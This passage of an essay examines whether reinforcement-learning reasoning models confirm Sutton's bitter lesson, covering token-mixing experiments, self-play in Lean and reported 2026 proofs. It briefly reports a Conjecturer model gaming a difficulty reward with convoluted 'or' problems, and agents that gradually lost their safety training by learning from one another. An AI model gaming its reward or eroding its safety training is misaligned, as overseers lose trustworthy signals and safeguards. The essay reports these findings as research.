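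The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with that word and generate the rest itself, its pass@1 rose to 13.2%, a rise equal to 35% of the trained model's gain. A single word can't contain any reasoning about a problem, so this part of the gain must come from a way of working that the base model already had but seldom used.

The later choices contributed more, and simple rules couldn't reproduce them:

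| What the base model did | pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Wrote freely | 10.0 |
| Began with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Began with "Alright", then took its own favourite token wherever the models disagreed | 14.7 |
| Took the trained model's token wherever the models disagreed | 18.4 |
| Wrote "Wait" at fixed kinds of places | 4.5 |

The last row shows why words such as "wait" should not be counted as signs of reasoning. A pause helps when something needs checking but otherwise interrupts good work. In a sample of successful answers, only about 3% of the borrowed tokens were openings, pauses or similar words, and three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may make the model better at recognizing when its reasoning has gone wrong.

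They also tried making the base model favour its own most likely answers, without using the trained model. This improved results on MATH-500 but brought no consistent gain on the AIME. So on hard problems, training did more than make the base model's most likely answers even more likely.

The change is larger than the 4% figure suggests. The mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained about 250 borrowed ones, and every borrowed token also influenced what the base model wrote next. If only ten of the 250 mattered, and the base model would have made each of those ten choices a third of the time, it would make all ten about once in 59,000 attempts. Choices that are individually ordinary can be very unlikely in combination, and Wang and colleagues found the same effect in their chains of operations.

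The base model and the trained model had almost the same pass@256, 61.6% and 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The mixture reached 67.5%, clearly above the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Training had therefore taught useful choices and also reduced variety, and the two effects can be separated. Because of the reduced variety, a trained model's own pass@256 can understate what it has learned.

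The experiment can't show where the right choices came from, because choosing them required the trained model, and the mixture isn't a base model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which outputs a model produces without changing how it represents arithmetic errors. This would fit the view that the knowledge was already there and training improved its use, at least for arithmetic.

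### Open problems that AI systems have solved

These experiments all used fairly small models on problems with known answers. In 2026, AI systems settled questions that nobody had answered before, so their training text could not have contained the solutions.

One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to find true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to $2^n$ steps, and the hypothesis was that any method's running time must grow exponentially with $n$. An OpenAI system refuted it in October. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation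 in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), reporting that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which both companies released that month. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s.

The refutation is especially hard to explain as imitation, because many published results had assumed the hypothesis was true. Even if the systems combined ideas that were each already in the literature, finding the combination was a discovery, as it is in much human mathematics.

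OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed enough about how they trained these systems to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of pretraining, which was improving unusually fast in 2026. A long run with a proof checker can also find a proof that the model very rarely produces, much as best-of-N sampling can. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a developer would have to give the base model the same tools, checker and amount of computation, and see whether it ever found the proof.

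## How much human knowledge the method still relies on

Premise 4 is that developers build in little human knowledge. Yet even a system that proves a new theorem can depend heavily on human work, from the text it learned on to the program that checked its proof. One way to test the premise is to list what people supplied to a reasoning model and ask whether computation could have produced each item instead. R1-Zero is a useful test case because DeepSeek gave it less guidance than most models get.

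| What people supplied | In R1-Zero | Can more compute replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 14.8 trillion tokens | In board games, yes; in language, not so far |
| Starter examples of good reasoning | None | Yes, given a strong base model |
| Problems and their answers | About 80,000 | Mostly, where a program can check the answers |
| The checking rule | Answer matching and code tests | Only in part |
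| A practice environment | Software that runs the model's code | Seldom |

### Pretraining text and starter examples

Reinforcement learning needs a first success to reward, and in language, pretraining makes that success possible. Suppose a problem has a solution 20 tokens long, in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A model that picked tokens at random would write that solution about once in $10^{94}$ attempts. If a billion other solutions were just as good, the odds would still be one in $10^{85}$. Go is different because every game has a winner, however badly both sides play. AlphaZero therefore had rewards to learn from immediately and did not need human games.

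*Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language tasks often lack a well-defined environment or a reliable automatic check. It describes fully self-driven improvement as still an open direction. Even SPICE, in which a model sets itself problems, draws those problems from documents that people wrote.

Some researchers are trying to start without any human text. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 project in which an agent builds up mathematics from axioms alone. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, has founded Ineffable Intelligence to build superintelligence with the methods that worked in games. The company is valued at $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). One of its investors, Sequoia Capital, promises "No pre-training. No imitation."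 in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, but the company has not yet achieved this aim.

Reasoning models are far from this, judging by the proportions of their training data. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers averaged 10,000 tokens, they came to about 53 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the text in its pretraining. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had nearly the reverse balance. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that it saw around 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million of its own. Those figures leave out any text other than proofs that went into the system.

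Developers also use models to write more training text. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 trained on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens and that Nvidia has released about 10 trillion. This turns computation into training text, but the models that write it learned from people. Synthetic text also seems to work best as a supplement to human text. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and co-authors found that this happens when synthetic text replaces human text, but not when the two accumulate together.

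Starter examples are the easiest input to do without, since R1-Zero was given none and still learned to reason. But they can be needed again when a model takes on a new role. When Bailey and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model judge mathematical problems, it used the right format only 54.7% of the time. They fixed this by training it on 2,048 examples made with GPT-4.1 mini.

### Problems that a model writes for itself

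*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses no human-written problems. A single model proposes programming tasks and solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out one of these from the other two. For example, if the program adds up the squares of a list of numbers, the model might get the program and the list 1, 2, 3 and have to predict the output, 14. It might instead get the program and the output 14 and have to find a list that works, or get some inputs and outputs and have to write the program. Python runs the code to produce the answers, so nobody has to write them.

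The model also earns a reward for proposing useful tasks. If $s$ is the share of its own attempts that succeed, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the model attempts each task eight times, a task it solves once earns 0.875, one it solves seven times earns 0.125, and one it always or never solves earns 0.

Two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on average in mathematics, although they had practised only on programs. The method's combined average for mathematics and programming was 1.8 points higher than that of earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. Larger models improved more, with versions of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gaining 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. The mathematics scores should be treated with some caution because Qwen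 models can improve at mathematics even when rewards are random. People still supplied the base model, the Python interpreter, the three types of task and the instruction to make each new task different from earlier ones.

It is less clear whether this can continue for long. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that self-play in language models often collapses after early gains, and attributes this to a lack of variety that is easy to miss. A model may avoid repeating itself within one batch but return to the same problems later, or change the wording while practising the same skill. The reward for difficulty also has a weakness, because a needlessly convoluted problem that the model solves once in eight tries earns 0.875 whether or not the model learns anything from it.

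Bailey and colleagues saw this happen in formal mathematics, where a model writes proofs in the language Lean and a program verifies them. They began with 3,323 problems to solve. For each one still unsolved, a model called the Conjecturer wrote an easier, related problem for another model, the Solver, to practise on. When they rewarded the Conjecturer for difficulty alone, over 80% of its problems eventually had conclusions that joined several alternatives with "or", and these problems no longer helped the Solver.

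To fix this, they added a judge, the Guide, which is the same kind of model with fixed parameters. It scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to the unsolved one. The Conjecturer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the Guide's score, so it gets little reward for a messy problem, however hard. With the Guide, the fitted ceiling was 7% higher than with the best ordinary reinforcement learning, well above the 1.1% variation in the fit. Keeping the Conjecturer fixed worked less well, because the Solver soon learned all it could from its problems. Silver and Sutton had predicted that a learner would quickly outgrow any static way of generating data.

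After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter Solver had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. But the Solver had tried each problem about 1,600 times, at eight attempts per round. The comparison shows what long practice can achieve on a fixed set of problems, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is the better prover.

Keeping the training run working well took a good deal of human effort. Bailey and colleagues read the generated problems during a long trial run, identified flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions so that it marked down problems with those flaws. The final instructions favour simple conclusions and no redundant premises, which reflects a human view of a good mathematical problem. They also withheld rewards from proofs that used Lean's "try" command, because the Solver kept getting caught in infinite loops with it.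 Bailey and colleagues tested three loss functions, and CISPO, which the ScaleRL team had preferred, did worst because the model's answers lost their variety.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which collapse was normal unless researchers controlled which data entered training and tied the reward to something outside the model. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a finding that task choice matters more for stability than reward design. Bailey and colleagues improved the tasks by changing the reward, so the two may be hard to separate. Either way, computation can already replace most human-written problems in programming and formal mathematics, but it has not replaced human judgement about which problems are worth practising on.

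### Checkers and practice environments

Both projects relied on human-built software to check whether answers were correct. Python and Lean took experts years to build, but one Lean checker can verify any number of proofs. This human contribution is therefore fixed, much like the rules of Go for AlphaZero, and more computation allows more practice from the same expert work.

Where no such program exists, a model can check itself. *R-Diverse* describes R-Zero, in which one model writes questions, another answers them, and the rewards depend on signals such as how consistent the answers are. Rewarding consistency has the same weakness as voting, because it reinforces a common mistake as readily as a right answer.

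Another option is to train the checker as well. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the problem-writer and the solver, with no outside data. A judge that keeps learning might keep up with an improving solver better than a fixed one would. But if all three learn only from one another, they have no way to correct an error they share. The method also depends on the generation-verification gap, the margin by which a model is better at judging answers than at writing them. Once that gap closes, the solver can learn little more from the judge.

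The Guide is better evidence that a learned judge can work, because no simple program can measure clarity and relevance. Its scores stayed high throughout the run, probably because the problems were good and not because the Conjecturer had learned to exploit its flaws, since the share of problems with "or" conclusions also stayed close to that of the original set. The Guide had an easier task than most judges because Lean still checked whether proofs were correct.

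Practice environments for other kinds of work need more people. Patel's interview with Sutton included an advertisement for a company that builds realistic training environments with the help of "a massive network of subject-matter experts". A simulation of office work or engineering needs its own files, tools and measures of success, and a specialist has to confirm that these resemble the real job. Researchers have also begun using models to build environments. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) cites one project that generates environments whose results a program can verify. Much of the work for which companies hire specialists can't be checked this way.

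### Sutton's own judgement

Sutton doesn't regard language models as a clear success for his thesis. He told Patel in 2025 that they learn to mimic people, because the training text shows them a situation and what a person did in it, whereas a reinforcement learning system learns by acting and observing what happens. He also rejects the idea that pretraining provides useful prior knowledge. In his view, something counts as prior knowledge only if the system can later find out whether it was true, and there is no right thing to say for a system without a goal.

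Patel asked Sutton whether language models were a case of the bitter lesson. Sutton said they clearly use massive computation and scale with it "up to the limits of the Internet", but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as happened to earlier methods that relied on human knowledge. Patel asked why developers couldn't start from a language model and add experience later. Sutton agreed that this wasn't bad in principle, but said that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that people get locked into the approach that uses human knowledge.

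Silver and Sutton focus instead on the source of the reward. If an expert judges an agent's proposal in advance, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They want rewards to measure consequences, such as whether someone enjoyed a cake rather than whether the recipe looked good. They also imagine agents trained on the thought of earlier times. Such an agent might have explained a physical problem through spirits 5,000 years ago and through Newton's mechanics 300 years ago. People needed experiments to move beyond each way of thinking, and an agent that can't run any would become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

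Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen in July 2026 to start his own, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). He founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and the two discussed it that August in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. According to the podcast's summary, Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, while The Next Web reports him saying that language accounts for perhaps a quarter. These claims differ slightly, since a model could fail to capture everything language involves, or could do things beyond language. Either way, the figure is a rough judgement rather than a measurement.

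Sutton also called synthetic data "a big mistake". Somebody has to decide what to generate, which brings back the human judgement he wants to remove, and he considers any simulation of the world microscopic compared with the world itself. This objection also applies to practice environments. It is weakest for mathematics, where Lean's rules are the whole subject rather than an approximation of something larger.

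At a conference in July, Sutton presented his alternative, a design called OaK, in which the agent sets its own subproblems and learns skills to solve them. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, reports that Sutton advised against building in what people have discovered and admitted that nobody can build OaK yet. Testing claim (b) requires comparing language models with a system of this kind, and for now there isn't one.

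### Which reply meets which objection

Defenders of language models answer that text is data for a general learner, unlike rules written in by hand. Deep Blue's developers encoded the value of a well-placed rook, whereas nobody at DeepSeek encoded what R1-Zero should do with a square root. This answers the objection that pretraining amounts to building in knowledge, at least as the 2019 essay uses the idea, but not the objection that the supply of text is limited. The Next Web cites a projection by Epoch AI that developers will have used all public human text, around 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. That is only about 20 times what R1-Zero's base model used, so a method that depends on more human text can't scale arbitrarily.

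Sutton claims that starting from human knowledge always turns out badly. AlphaGo learned from human games as well as from self-play, but its developers were still able to drop the human games in its successors. Sutton told Patel that one of those successors, AlphaZero, was better precisely because it learned from experience alone. This history supports using human data as a temporary measure, and it also supports Sutton's view that learning from experience wins in the end. It is an imperfect guide to language, though, because a language model that starts from nothing may never earn its first reward.

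A third reply, which addresses the argument about ceilings, is that a system that starts from human knowledge need not stay limited by it. Patel made a version of this reply when he said that imitation lets a model get some answers right, which gives experience something to build on. Sutton disagreed, but AlphaProof, which he and Silver present as an early sign of the era of experience, began with human proofs. A proof checker gives the kind of reward Sutton and Silver ask for, because it accepts any valid proof, even one that an expert wouldn't have expected to work. The open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 show that training on human text doesn't limit a system to the mathematics people already knew.

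Reinforcement learning answers the objection that language models have no goal. A model training for a mathematics test has right answers to aim for, which a base model lacks, and Sutton conceded to Patel that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof. The Decoder reports that he describes discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention. A step of GRPO includes all three.

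None of these replies answers Sutton's complaint that language models don't learn while people use them. Patel pointed out that a model can abandon a failing approach within a chain of thought, but its parameters stay the same and the model doesn't retain the lesson in the next conversation. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, has argued that language models are more like ghosts distilled from human writing than animals that grow up through experience, and that improving them is a legitimate path. His argument challenges Sutton's standard but doesn't show that the models meet it. Still, the 2019 essay doesn't require a system to learn during use, so reasoning models could support the essay and still fall well short of what Sutton now means by intelligence.

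### How far the gains reach

The replies work best in mathematics and programming, so it matters how much reasoning models improve on other tasks. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on its collection of benchmarks. The reasoning models showed essentially no gain on about 10% of the benchmarks and improved by more than five percentage points on most of the rest. Two benchmarks with little improvement were a test of fiction writing and GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photo.

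Epoch AI suggests that fiction is hard to evaluate and therefore hard to train on, and that GeoBench may depend more on how well a model handles images. Neither explanation covers every case. Reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, another test that uses images. On AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers, o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, even though the latter had a reputation for good writing and had probably used more training compute.

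The 90% figure is also weak evidence about work in general, because benchmarks mostly contain tasks with answers that are easy to check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reasoning training helps with 95% of such tasks but only 40% of others. If nine in ten tasks in a benchmark collection are easy to check, the training would help with about 90% of the collection. If only three in ten tasks in a real job are easy to check, it would help with about 57% of the job.

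Developers are trying to close this gap. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's work on the 2025 mathematical olympiad included general techniques for improving models on tasks that are hard to verify. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* notes that researchers extended self-play to open-ended writing in 2026. *J-Zero* cites another project from that year, which trains models for open-ended tasks with rubrics (lists of criteria) and pretraining text. Because the project depends on that text, its practice material again includes human writing.

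Other findings suggest what goes wrong without a firm check. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that when language models talk to themselves for many turns, the conversations drift towards the same few patterns whatever the topic. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* describes a study in which an isolated group of agents that learned from one another gradually lost their safety training. In both cases, something that nobody was measuring got worse. The Guide's success shows that a learned judge can protect a quality that is hard to measure, but the judge was used alongside a strict test of correctness. None of this work shows the quality of fiction or advice rising steadily with training compute, as o1's performance did.

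### What "general" means in "general methods"

Sutton's own examples of general methods also needed people to define success. For a chess program, success is checkmate, and for a speech recogniser, it is matching the known words in a set of recordings. A method can therefore be general even if people define success for it, as long as the method itself contains nothing specific to the subject. By that standard, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is general.

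But the amount of human work needed to define success varies greatly between fields. Lean can check proofs in all the mathematics that people can state formally, while a health adviser needs a different measure from a novelist. Silver and Sutton reply that the world offers many usable signals, such as costs, exam results and resting heart rates, and that users could help a system choose and combine them. But a lower heart rate may take months to appear, and it may not be what the patient most needed. Choosing signals for medicine takes much of the knowledge that a good doctor has, whereas choosing one for chess took almost none. The procedure for training a reasoning model may therefore transfer unchanged from mathematics to medicine while the human contribution grows, and faster chips alone do little to reduce that contribution.
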